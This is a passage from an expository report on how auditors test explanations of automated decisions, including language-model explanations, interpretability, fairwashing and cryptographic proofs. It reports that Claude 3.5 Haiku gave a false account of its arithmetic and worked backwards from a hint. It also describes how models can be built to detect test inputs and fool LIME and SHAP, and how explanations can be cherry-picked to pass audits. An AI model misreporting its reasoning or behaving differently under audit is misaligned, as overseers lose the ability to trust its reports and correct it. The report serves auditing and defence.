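3. For each doubtful claim, plan up to three tests whose results the claim predicts.
4. Run the decision model on the altered inputs and mark the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

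FAX keeps corroborated claims and removes or rewrites refuted ones. It omits inconclusive claims or presents them as uncertain. In one example, a draft explanation is that a computer player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. To test this, the system can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three models that had learned to play a survival game with different aims. For each explanation, another language model wrote five predictions of what the game-playing model would do in altered scenes, and the researchers ran that model to check them. With FAX, 46 per cent of the predictions came true, against 20 per cent for the best alternative. When the language model that wrote the explanation reflected on its own draft, the figure was 18 per cent, almost the same as the 17 per cent without any review. Fluency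 scores were also close, at 0.97 with FAX and 0.99 without verification, so a reader judging by style would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

The 46 per cent figure is useful only for comparing methods under the same procedure, because each explanation was tested on its own five predictions, and these may be easier when the explanation makes simple claims. The figure does not measure the share of true statements. The benchmark is also small, with 41 scenarios. On three ordinary tabular datasets, FAX did about as well as earlier systems, but Kim and colleagues warn that on familiar data a language model can predict the outcome from general knowledge, without using the explanation.

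The verdict "refuted" can be wrong. FAX counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. In the loan example, the applicant is still declined when any one factor is reset, so a checker that used only the decision would delete true sentences about debt ratio, postcode and employment.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model for Learning Analytics*, check a language model's written explanations against a set of numbers. They trained a small language model to reproduce another model's estimates and to explain each one as a starting average plus or minus a contribution from each factor. For example, a student's estimated chance of going to college might be 0.31, made up of an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong mathematics, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus 0.01 that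 the listed factors leave unexplained.

The layered audit checks whether the arithmetic is consistent and whether the recommended decision agrees with the original model. It also checks whether the text describes the contributions correctly, cites factors that were influential, and states the unexplained remainder. On data about American high-school students, 98.8 per cent of the explanations passed and none contained an invented quantity. These checks address a fault found in an audit of credit scoring by Pratama and Tseng (2026), which Pan and colleagues cite. In that audit, language models reversed the signs of the contributions they had to describe, even with careful prompts.

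Passing the test shows only that the text matches the numbers. In simulations where Pan and colleagues knew the true effects, the language model reproduced an accurate source almost perfectly. When the source was a realistic machine learning model, the text was equally fluent, but nearly all the remaining error came from that model.

Pan and colleagues also compare the recommended decisions with a rule that always gives the most common decision. When one decision was far more common than the other, their language model drifted towards recommending the common one every time. If a lender declined 95 per cent of applicants, a system that always wrote "declined" would match the lender's decisions 95 per cent of the time.

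### Correct reasons with useless advice

An explanation can give a true reason and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family who apply for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the limit and they own a home they could live in, either of which disqualifies them. A language model explains that their assets are too high and cites the right regulation, but doesn't mention the home. The family reduce their assets, apply again, and are refused because they own a home.

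Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites, but not what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Auditors can work this out from the rules. Each set of facts that is enough for a refusal is a separate ground, and the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every ground. Citing a single ground is enough only if it shares a changeable fact with each of the others.

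The study turned seven sets of rules into programs whose decisions can be calculated exactly. Four control access to software, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of refusals with several grounds could not be reversed by addressing any single ground. Twenty language models were then given the rules, a request and the refusal, and wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log.

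| Models | Share of explanations with recourse validity, refusals that had several reasons |
|---|---|
| Open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| Open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Frontier models | 0.92 to 0.99 |

Even recent systems sometimes fail. The average for the frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, fell to 0.84 when a refusal had four or more independent grounds. Of the 17,859 explanations across all models that covered at least one ground completely, 37 per cent did not cite enough for any change to reverse the refusal.

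The usual checks missed this. Arunkumar V asked three language models to rate the explanations and measured how well the ratings separated those that offered recourse from those that did not. On the scale used, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations one of the two highest marks, and their ratings scored 0.56 to 0.62. Asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, the best model scored 0.97 and the worst 0.67. An auditor who uses a language model as a judge should therefore ask it whether changing the cited facts would change the outcome, and check a sample of its verdicts by running the decision system.

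Recourse validity is also a lenient test, because it measures only whether some change to the cited facts would work. The study then applied the changes that the explanations proposed. Three smaller models were asked to tell the person exactly what to change. They proposed something usable in 81 to 86 per cent of explanations, but only 17 to 21 per cent led to approval.

Asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal helped more. It raised recourse validity by 0.14 to 0.61 for each of the 14 open models that started below 0.90. The three smaller models averaged 0.95 when the prompt supplied every reason, calculated from the rules. An organisation that controls its decision system can therefore use software to work out the reasons and use the language model only to word them.

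An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete, so completeness needs a separate test. The invented lender's original notice passes but omits the postcode. In the study, 23 per cent of the explanations with recourse validity were incomplete. The housing letter has the opposite problem, because the ground it names is true but no help by itself. Both writers left out a reason that mattered, but only the family would discover the omission by following the advice.

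The rule systems are simplified, and the study gave every combination of facts equal weight, so its rates do not describe real applicants. The study also relied on a language model to extract the cited facts from each explanation, although the model's verdicts matched those from one person's labels in 95 per cent of a sample of 200. Some refusals have no remedy because they rest on facts a person cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45 to 86 per cent of the possible refusals with several reasons. A useful letter would need to tell these applicants that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether language models do so.

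## What each level of access lets an auditor establish

The tests described so far need different amounts of access to the system. A consumer group may have only past decisions and the explanations that came with them. A cooperating organisation can also let an auditor send new inputs to the model or to the software that produces the explanations. With full (white-box) access, the auditor can inspect and alter the model. The table shows which of four kinds of false explanation an auditor can catch at each level.

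| False explanation | Past decisions and explanations | Queries to the model | Queries to the explanation method too | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice omits postcode, which lowered the score | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A notice gives "short employment", but the model uses only postcode and the two always occur together | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The explanation software uses a different model from the one that decides | Rarely | Often, but not the cause | Usually | Yes, if the auditor can confirm which model is in use |
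| A language model describes a calculation it did not do, and both calculations give the same answer | No | No | No | Sometimes |

### Past decisions and explanations

If the records include the applications, the auditor can look for applicants who match on everything except postcode but received different decisions. Such pairs suggest that postcode mattered, but they may be rare. There are none at the lender that refuses people for their postcode but tells them the reason was short employment, because every applicant with short employment lives in a penalised postcode. The lender's records therefore fit both reasons equally well.

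Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how much an auditor can learn from records alone. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), they treat an explanation as a simple rule, g, that should match the model, f, within a region, R, around the case it explains. For example, a lender might claim that it declines everyone with a debt ratio above 45 per cent and less than a year in their job. The region contains all such applicants, and the rule is "decline". The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the rule is wrong:

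L = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R]

The auditor chooses an acceptable level of error, γ, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least that high. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss because an average cannot distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot choose further cases to test.

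The strength of the test then depends on how many sampled cases fall inside each region. If the lender's rule covers 1 per cent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 on which to test it. If the rule covers one applicant in a million, the sample will probably contain none apart from the applicant whose decision it explains, so the auditor could not tell whether the lender had made the rule up.

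Let λ be the share of the population that the smallest region covers. The paper's main theorem shows that unless the sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ or larger, every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations. A second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with a sample that also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the smallest region is the main obstacle.

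The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many features. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. Each explanation separates the classes with a straight boundary inside a ball. For a point on the outer sphere, any such explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

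Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never audit its explanations. That is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that each auditor fails on some models and explanations. They also accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. An auditor can also disprove a particular claim without being able to estimate how often such claims fail. If the lender claims to decline everyone in the region, one approved applicant there disproves it.

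The framework does not cover SHAP, because a list of contributions specifies neither a region nor a rule. The theorem therefore does not establish that SHAP values are hard to audit. But an auditor who has only records will still find it difficult to contradict SHAP values with other applicants' decisions, because the values imply nothing about those applicants.

A low local loss is also only a minimum requirement, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress. For example, the false reason "short employment" has a local loss of zero at the lender that uses only postcodes.

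### Queries to the model and the explanation method

An auditor who can query the model can test the rule about debt ratio and employment by creating applications inside the rule's region and submitting them, rather than waiting for suitable applicants. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 independent draws are enough to estimate the local loss to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region is. The auditor still needs to make the applications realistic, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

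An auditor who can query the model can also separate causes that always occur together in the records, for example by changing the postcode while keeping the employment history the same. If the stated reasons fail such a test, the auditor may not know why. The explanation method could be inaccurate, someone could have edited its output, or the software could be explaining an older version of the model.

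Access to the explanation method helps an auditor tell these faults apart. Suppose the auditor sends the lender with the additive model an application in which postcode lowers the score by 1.0, savings lower it by 0.1, and everything else is at baseline. The score is −0.1, so the lender declines the application, and a correct notice would put postcode first. If the software returns a list with postcode at the top but the notice mentions only savings, the lender removed postcode after the calculation. An auditor with access only to the model could establish that postcode caused the refusal, but would have to find a real applicant like this one to see the notice.

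The auditor should also ask for the method's settings. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many explanation methods involve random choices and adjustable parameters, which a provider can pick to make a discriminatory decision look harmless. LIME's parameters include how many altered copies of the input it makes, how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from it, and how many features it reports.

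Neither kind of query proves that the lender uses the same model for the auditor as for its customers. Yadav and colleagues describe how a model's owner could swap models for particular inputs, use one model to decide and another to explain, or change the model after an audit. An auditor could resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the recorded decisions. This would catch a careless swap, but not one by a lender that recognises the old applications.

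### Inspecting and altering the model

An auditor who has the parameters of an additive model can read each feature's contribution directly from them. For other models, having the parameters can make published numbers easier to check. An exact SHAP value requires the model's average output for every combination of known and unknown features. With 20 features and 100 background records to fill in the unknown values, this takes about 105 million model outputs, and few organisations would let an outsider request that many.

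*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network's parameters to avoid calculating each combination of features separately. Its algorithm finds upper and lower limits on a feature's contribution for a whole group of combinations. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group and tries again. On the German dataset, calculating every combination took 9 seconds and the new algorithm took 20. On the larger Default dataset, calculating every combination ran out of memory, but the new algorithm finished in 133 seconds. The algorithm can still take exponential time, and it did not find tight limits for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. An auditor who obtains exact values can tell whether a lender's approximate SHAP values are accurate, but not whether SHAP was the right method for the notice.

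Full access also allows tests of claims about intermediate steps. Suppose the lender uses a language model, and its letter claims that the model estimated the applicant's disposable income before comparing it with the repayments. Changing the salary on the application would not settle this, because salary could affect the decision in other ways. The auditor can instead alter the activity inside the network:

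1. Run two applications that differ only in income, one that the model approves and one that it declines, and record the internal activity for both.
2. Find a part of the network whose activity appears to track disposable income.
3. Run the declined application again, but replace the activity in that part with the activity from the approved application.
4. Check whether the decision changes, and repeat the test with activity from an unrelated application as a control.

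If the decision changed to "approve", that would be evidence that this part of the network carries information the decision depends on. If the decision stays the same, the claim is in doubt, but the network may carry the same information by a second route. The replacement can also put the network into a state that no real application would produce. Auditors therefore need to run several interventions and measure how much the probability of refusal changes, as well as whether the decision flips.

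Barez and colleagues point out that an auditor can find hints a model used but didn't mention, and mistakes it silently corrected, without looking inside the model. They add that the auditor needs white-box methods to find a hidden shortcut when the written reasoning is coherent.

Outsiders rarely have this much access. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), external audits examine datasets, models, technical documents and logs. In certain cases, the EU AI Act also requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to assess a high-risk system. But the Act doesn't specify techniques for explainability in audits. A company's own audit team can get access more easily, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders consider internal audits less credible and seldom see the results.

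### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. As Barez and colleagues recount, the model was asked to add 36 and 59. The researchers found internal features that worked like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup features.

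An auditor cannot tell from the answer alone which method the model used, because both methods give 95. Testing thousands of other sums would help only if the model made mistakes that one of the methods would not produce.

Barez and colleagues classify hidden shortcuts as failures of completeness and describe the resulting text as "lossy, not false". That description fits a text that lists some real steps and omits others, but it is too generous for a text that includes a step no part of the network performed, such as carrying a digit. An auditor should report invented steps separately from omissions, because adding detail would not correct an invented step.

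In another case from the same research, which Anthropic summarises in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including an intermediate value of 0.8, and arrived at 4. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen 0.8 so that the calculation would end in 4. Removing the hint could have shown that the answer depended on it, but not that the model had worked backwards.

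These findings come from circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on an 18-layer language model. It produces an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that were active for one prompt and how they influenced each other and the answer. To draw the graph, the researchers build a replacement model with parts that are easier to interpret. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that these parts, called cross-layer transcoders, receive the inputs to the network's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. The transcoders then predict the blocks' outputs in the same layer and all later ones.

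The transcoders' predictions are imperfect, so researchers add the prediction error back in to preserve the original outputs. Goodfire calls the result a local replacement model. Matching outputs are not evidence that the graph is complete, because the error term can contain anything the transcoders missed. Suppose the graph for a loan refusal attributes 70 per cent of the push towards refusal to identified features and 30 per cent to the error. Postcode could be absent from the identified features and still account for much of that 30 per cent. The auditor should therefore report the size of the error for each prompt, and before claiming that a factor had no influence, should run a separate test that changes that factor.

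The transcoders also replace only the MLP blocks, so they do not explain why the attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, moved particular information. Because each graph covers a single prompt, a graph for one applicant is weak evidence about how the model treats others. Circuit tracing is more useful for refuting a specific claim about how a model reached an answer than for certifying that an explanation is complete.

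### Proof without disclosure

If a lender refuses to reveal its model's parameters, its customers have to trust that it ran the declared explanation method on the model that made the decision. Yadav and colleagues' ExpProof system removes the need for that trust with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a published string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, so the lender cannot later substitute others. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without disclosing the data.

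The lender commits to its model once. For each application, it then sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. Because LIME uses random samples, the lender could otherwise rerun it until it got a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by generating the samples from two random numbers, one that the lender commits to beforehand and one that the customer supplies.

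The proof must also show that the lender found the right weights for LIME's simple model. Repeating the whole optimisation inside the proof would be slow, so the lender supplies its weights, w, with the solution to a related "dual" problem. LIME minimises an error, l(w), and the dual value, g, can never exceed the lowest achievable error. The error of the lender's weights is therefore at most l(w) − g above that minimum. The customer's check fails if this gap is larger than the agreed tolerance.

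In tests on three standard datasets, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. These times are not a reliable guide for the much larger models that many lenders use.

A LIME explanation can be unfaithful even when its proof is valid. If an applicant is far below the passing score, the model may refuse every slightly altered copy that LIME makes, and the fitted weights will not show what would have led to approval. ExpProof would still certify that this explanation was computed correctly. Yadav and colleagues offer a variant, BorderLIME, which moves away from the applicant until the decision changes and explains the model at that point. In their tests, its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, but a proof took almost five minutes.

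The same problem applies to any declared method. If a lender declared that it calculates all contributions and reports the two largest other than postcode, it could prove cryptographically that it had followed this procedure for every applicant. An auditor would still need to read the procedure and test whether its output is faithful.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop a lender from training a model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, a form of fairwashing. They suggest adding a proof of training, which *ZKBoost* (2026) provides for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model from many decision trees. The proof shows that a model came from running the stated training algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. This would rule out a hidden change to the algorithm, but the lender could still have altered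 the data before committing to them.

### Reasons with a guarantee

Formal explanations take a different approach, because they guarantee something about the model's behaviour. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, study sets of features that are enough to fix a decision. For a model f and an input x, a set of features E is a robust explanation if

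f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on E and differs by at most ε on each other feature.

The explanation is optimal if removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. This guarantee covers every value the other features can take within the limit, whereas the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues measures the effect of replacing those features with particular values.

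For the original loan applicant, a formal explanation could read: "With this debt ratio and this length of employment, we would decline the application whatever the postcode and savings." Suppose that savings can add at most 0.5 to the score, employment at most 0.3, and postcode nothing. With debt ratio and employment fixed, the highest possible score is then 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.3, which is still a refusal. Neither reason is enough alone, so the explanation is optimal, and it does not include postcode as a reason.

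An equally valid explanation consists of debt ratio and postcode, because with those two fixed the highest possible score is 1.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.7. The order in which the software considers the features determines which explanation the lender gets. A common procedure starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it could change the decision. If the software considers postcode first, it releases postcode and ends up with debt ratio and employment, but if it considers employment first, it ends up with debt ratio and postcode. A lender could therefore choose the order that hides the postcode and still provide a mathematical guarantee. An auditor should ask for every minimal set of reasons, or at least check whether any of them includes postcode.

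The amount of computation depends heavily on the model. An additive model needs only a few sums. A neural network needs a separate proof for each release, and proof time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma and colleagues timed this for image classifiers, with a limit of 60 seconds for each question about a pixel or group of pixels. Standard robust explanations took about 45 minutes per image for handwritten digits on a three-layer network, and more than seven hours per image for colour photographs on a seven-layer network.

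Even then, the software often could not determine whether a pixel mattered. On the seven-layer network, explanations of handwritten digits contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, all included because the software ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose keeping undecided features in a separate group. Their version takes less than two hours for the colour photographs and finds pixels where a change provably alters the answer. For the digits on the seven-layer network, it found about 207 such pixels per image and left 249 undecided.

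A loan model with 20 features requires far fewer proofs than an image model with hundreds of pixels, so formal explanations are more practical for credit than these times suggest. The choice of ε still matters, because a guarantee that covers changes in savings of up to £500 is no help to an applicant who could save £5,000.

### Models that people can read

Auditors use all these methods because nobody can read the model directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. A separate explanation that matched a black-box model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person affected may not know whether theirs is one of them.

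The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. A lender can test this on its own data by training a simple model and a black box on the same past loans, then comparing their errors on loans not used in training. If the black box predicts defaults no better, the lender has little reason to accept the extra cost of auditing its explanations. If the black box is much better, switching to the simple model would mean refusing more people who would have repaid, or lending to more who cannot.

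A simple form also doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model. An additive model with 300 terms is difficult to read, and one whose main input is a credit score bought from another company still depends on the black box that produced the score. Such models can still be easier to audit. Boetius and colleagues note that exact SHAP values can be calculated efficiently for additive models and for models built from decision trees, including ones too large for a person to follow, but that this is intractable for neural networks in general.

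A readable model also helps only people allowed to see it. The lender that omitted postcode had a readable model, but an applicant who received only the notice could not have found the omission.

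## Explanations arranged to pass an audit

A lender that wants to hide its use of postcodes has better options than deleting them from a notice, because it usually chooses the explanation method and sometimes knows which tests the auditor will run. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers one demographic group for no justified reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant that someone from another group would have received the loan, but it can mask the preference by saying that double the income would have been enough.

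An organisation can also build a model that behaves well under test, or show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers played the dishonest party, so it shows that such deception is possible but not how often it happens.

### Models that treat test inputs differently

To explain one decision, LIME and SHAP feed the model many artificial inputs, which often look unlike any real case. A program that can distinguish artificial inputs from real ones can give the explanation method different answers from those it gives the public.

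Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such programs from a biased model f, a harmless model ψ and a detector that chooses between them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial.

They trained the detector on real records mixed with copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. Each biased model used a single sensitive feature: race for 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, the white share of the population for 1,994 American communities, and gender for 1,000 German loan applicants. The harmless models used one or two other features.

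The program made the same decisions about real people as the biased model, but the disguise almost always worked against LIME. When the harmless model used one feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in two datasets and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants.

SHAP was slightly harder to fool. The sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, or in about 70 per cent when the harmless model used two features. SHAP's contributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which tends to spread them over several features. The program also matched the biased model on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases, so a lender using it would discriminate less than it intended.

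Changing LIME's distance weighting, or the number of background groups in SHAP, did not defeat the disguise. Programs built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but programs built to fool SHAP had some success against LIME. The disguise failed when the detector could not distinguish artificial inputs from real ones, which is the factor an auditor can control most. If the auditor swaps one real postcode for another and changes the street address to match, the detector has very little evidence that the input is artificial.

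Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, offer a check for auditors who still want to use LIME or SHAP. The auditor collects real cases that the organisation is unlikely to have used in training and records the model's decision on each. The auditor then compares the decision on every artificial input with the decisions on the most similar real cases. If these decisions differ much more often than decisions on similar real cases differ from each other, the model is probably treating artificial and real inputs differently. They report that the check detected such models on real datasets and revealed the features the models had hidden.

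An honest model could also fail this check. The second invented lender, which refuses people only for their postcode, would approve an artificial applicant with short employment and a good postcode, even though it had refused every real applicant with short employment. The auditor should treat a clash as a reason to investigate further. The check also assumes the organisation does not know when the audit takes place.

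### A stand-in for the model

An organisation that does know can present a different model altogether. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that an organisation's models are fair. In one of their scenarios, a group of people complain about a company's decisions, and the company responds with a short list of if-then rules that supposedly describes its model. Their program looks for rule lists that minimise

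(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company sets β higher if it cares more about looking fair, and λ higher if it wants a shorter list.

One of the models used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model in 90.8 per cent of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put gender second for the model and last for the rule list. The method worked less well on criminal records, where cutting the unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 reduced agreement to 74.8 per cent.

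High agreement with a model is weak evidence that a stand-in is faithful to it. Suppose a model approves 200 of 500 men and 135 of 500 women, a gap of 0.13. A stand-in that approves the same people plus 36 more women reduces the gap to 0.058 and still agrees with the model in 96.4 per cent of cases. An auditor who can query the real model should therefore check which people the two disagree about, who in this example are all women the model refused.

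Explaining single decisions was easier still, because the rule list had to match the model's output for only one person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had placed in the lower income group. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave her the same result as the model and had zero unfairness among people similar to her. The auditor can also test such a list on those similar people by measuring its local loss, as described in the previous section.

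Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that auditors cannot reliably catch fairwashed explanations by adding cases, even though the rule lists for whole groups tended to fit new cases slightly less well than the cases they were made for. Fairwashed explanations still worked for decisions outside the original group, and could carry over from one model to another. The paper proposes measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. A wide range means the company had room to choose a flattering explanation, but does not prove that it did.

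All these checks need access to the real model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that gives auditors a separate interface to a fair model instead of the real one. It proves that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect the swap, however many queries they send.

Their remedy is to compare the company's answers with a second source that the company does not control, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive. The two sources rarely match perfectly, so the auditor must know how many mismatches to expect from an honest company. In their experiment, the auditor inferred people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time, which would produce mismatches in about 5.8 per cent of comparisons. If the company altered 10 per cent of its answers to the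 auditor, the rate would rise to 0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058, or 14.6 per cent. Over 127 comparisons, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches instead of 7.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation only 70 per cent of the time, using 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries. The auditor must also take the 94.2 per cent figure from an outside source. A company that could influence this figure could make its alterations look like ordinary noise.

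The experiment tested decisions, but an auditor can test explanations in the same way. The auditor of the invented lender could ask refused applicants for their notices, submit the same applications through the audit interface, and compare the decisions and reasons. Cryptographic proofs that the lender ran the declared model would give stronger protection, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation does not currently support such proofs.

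Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from this kind of research that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. They argue that observational data cannot settle the question without causal assumptions. This is a good reason to reject a SHAP chart as proof that a whole model is fair. An auditor needs much less to show that one notice left out postcode, because the auditor can experiment by changing the postcode on that application and checking whether the decision changes.

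### One explanation out of many

A lender can also mislead people with an entirely true explanation, such as the counterfactual that changes debt ratio and employment but leaves out postcode.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define when such a choice is cherry-picking. They take all the counterfactuals that the provider's models and methods could produce for a case and rank them by the provider's measure of quality, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e for input x is cherry-picked if rankₓ(e) > 1, meaning that another candidate ranks above it.

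In their example, a lender has refused a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each row of the table gives a set of changes that would have led to approval. To calculate the distance, the researchers scaled income and age to run from 0 to 1 and counted a change of gender or contract as 1.

| Changes that would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance |
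|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender prefers the fewest changes, it has to report the first row, which reveals that gender mattered. But it could look at the candidates first, then say it prefers the shortest distance and report the row with an income of €26,000. Both measures are standard. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender discloses a respectable procedure and withholds the one it used.

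They then studied whether auditors with different amounts of access could detect cherry-picking. An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated measure of quality, and can rerun everything. The researchers tested this on census data with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, while secretly avoiding any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated measure was distance, an auditor could detect the selection from ten cases. When it was the number of changes, an auditor would find nothing wrong in ten cases, and in a hundred would find eight explanations that were not the best available. Many counterfactuals tie on the number of changes, so a provider can often avoid changing sensitive features without breaking its stated rule.

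An auditor with partial access might not know the random seeds and could instead look for a drop in the quality of the explanations. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so narrowing the search sometimes improves the result. Changing the seeds often affected quality as much as the cherry-picking did.

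Detection from the explanations alone is almost impossible in practice. One exception is when a lender claims to use a simple type of model, such as a linear one, but according to its letters, an income above €50,000 helps women and counts against men. No linear model of income and gender could have both effects.

Even an exact reproduction of the explanation proves only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried twenty other seeds without disclosing the results.

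Despite these findings, an auditor who can query the model can still check an explanation. Hinns and colleagues ask whether the provider broke its own selection rule, which depends on facts that only the provider knows, but the auditor does not have to settle that question. In the example, the auditor could raise the woman's income to €28,000 and submit the application once as a woman and once as a man. If only the man gets the loan, gender is a decision driver and the explanation left it out, whatever the lender intended.

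### Choosing which factors to check

Testing every factor in every case takes a lot of resources, so an auditor may have to choose which factors to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on the factors an explanation presents as important, though it seems sensible, rewards explanations that leave factors out.

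In their set-up, a language model answers a question and rates the importance of each factor in the input from 0 to 1. The correct rating is the factor's influence, defined as the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer:

Δⱼ = P(answer with factor j replaced ≠ original answer).

The auditor estimates this by making n replacements and counting how many change the answer. If two out of three replacement postcodes change a decision, the estimate, D̂, is 0.67. The Counterfactual Brier Score (CBS) compares the model's ratings, p, with these estimates:

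CBS = −Σⱼ (pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)².

The best possible score is zero. The average cost of a check on factor j is

(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n.

The first term is the error in the rating. The second is noise from making only n replacements, and the rating doesn't affect it. So if the auditor checks every factor, the model gets its best expected score by reporting each factor's true influence.

This is no longer true if the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings. The auditor never checks a factor rated zero, so that factor adds no penalty, while an honestly rated factor still adds a penalty from noise. Suppose debt ratio has an influence of 0.9 and postcode has 0.5, and the auditor checks one factor per case with three replacements. The noise penalty is 0.9 × 0.1/3 = 0.03 for debt ratio and 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.083 for postcode. The table gives the expected scores, where closer to zero is better.

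| Ratings the model reports | Checks follow the ratings | Checks are random | 10 per cent of checks are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.9, postcode 0.5 (true) | −0.049 | −0.057 | −0.050 |
| Debt ratio 0.9, postcode 0 | −0.030 | −0.182 | −0.045 |
| Both 0 | 0 | −0.587 | −0.059 |

When the ratings determine what gets checked, leaving out postcode scores better than an honest explanation, and reporting nothing scores best. With random checks, the honest explanation scores best and reporting nothing scores worst. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports would create the opposite problem, because it could earn the reward by reporting factors that had no influence.

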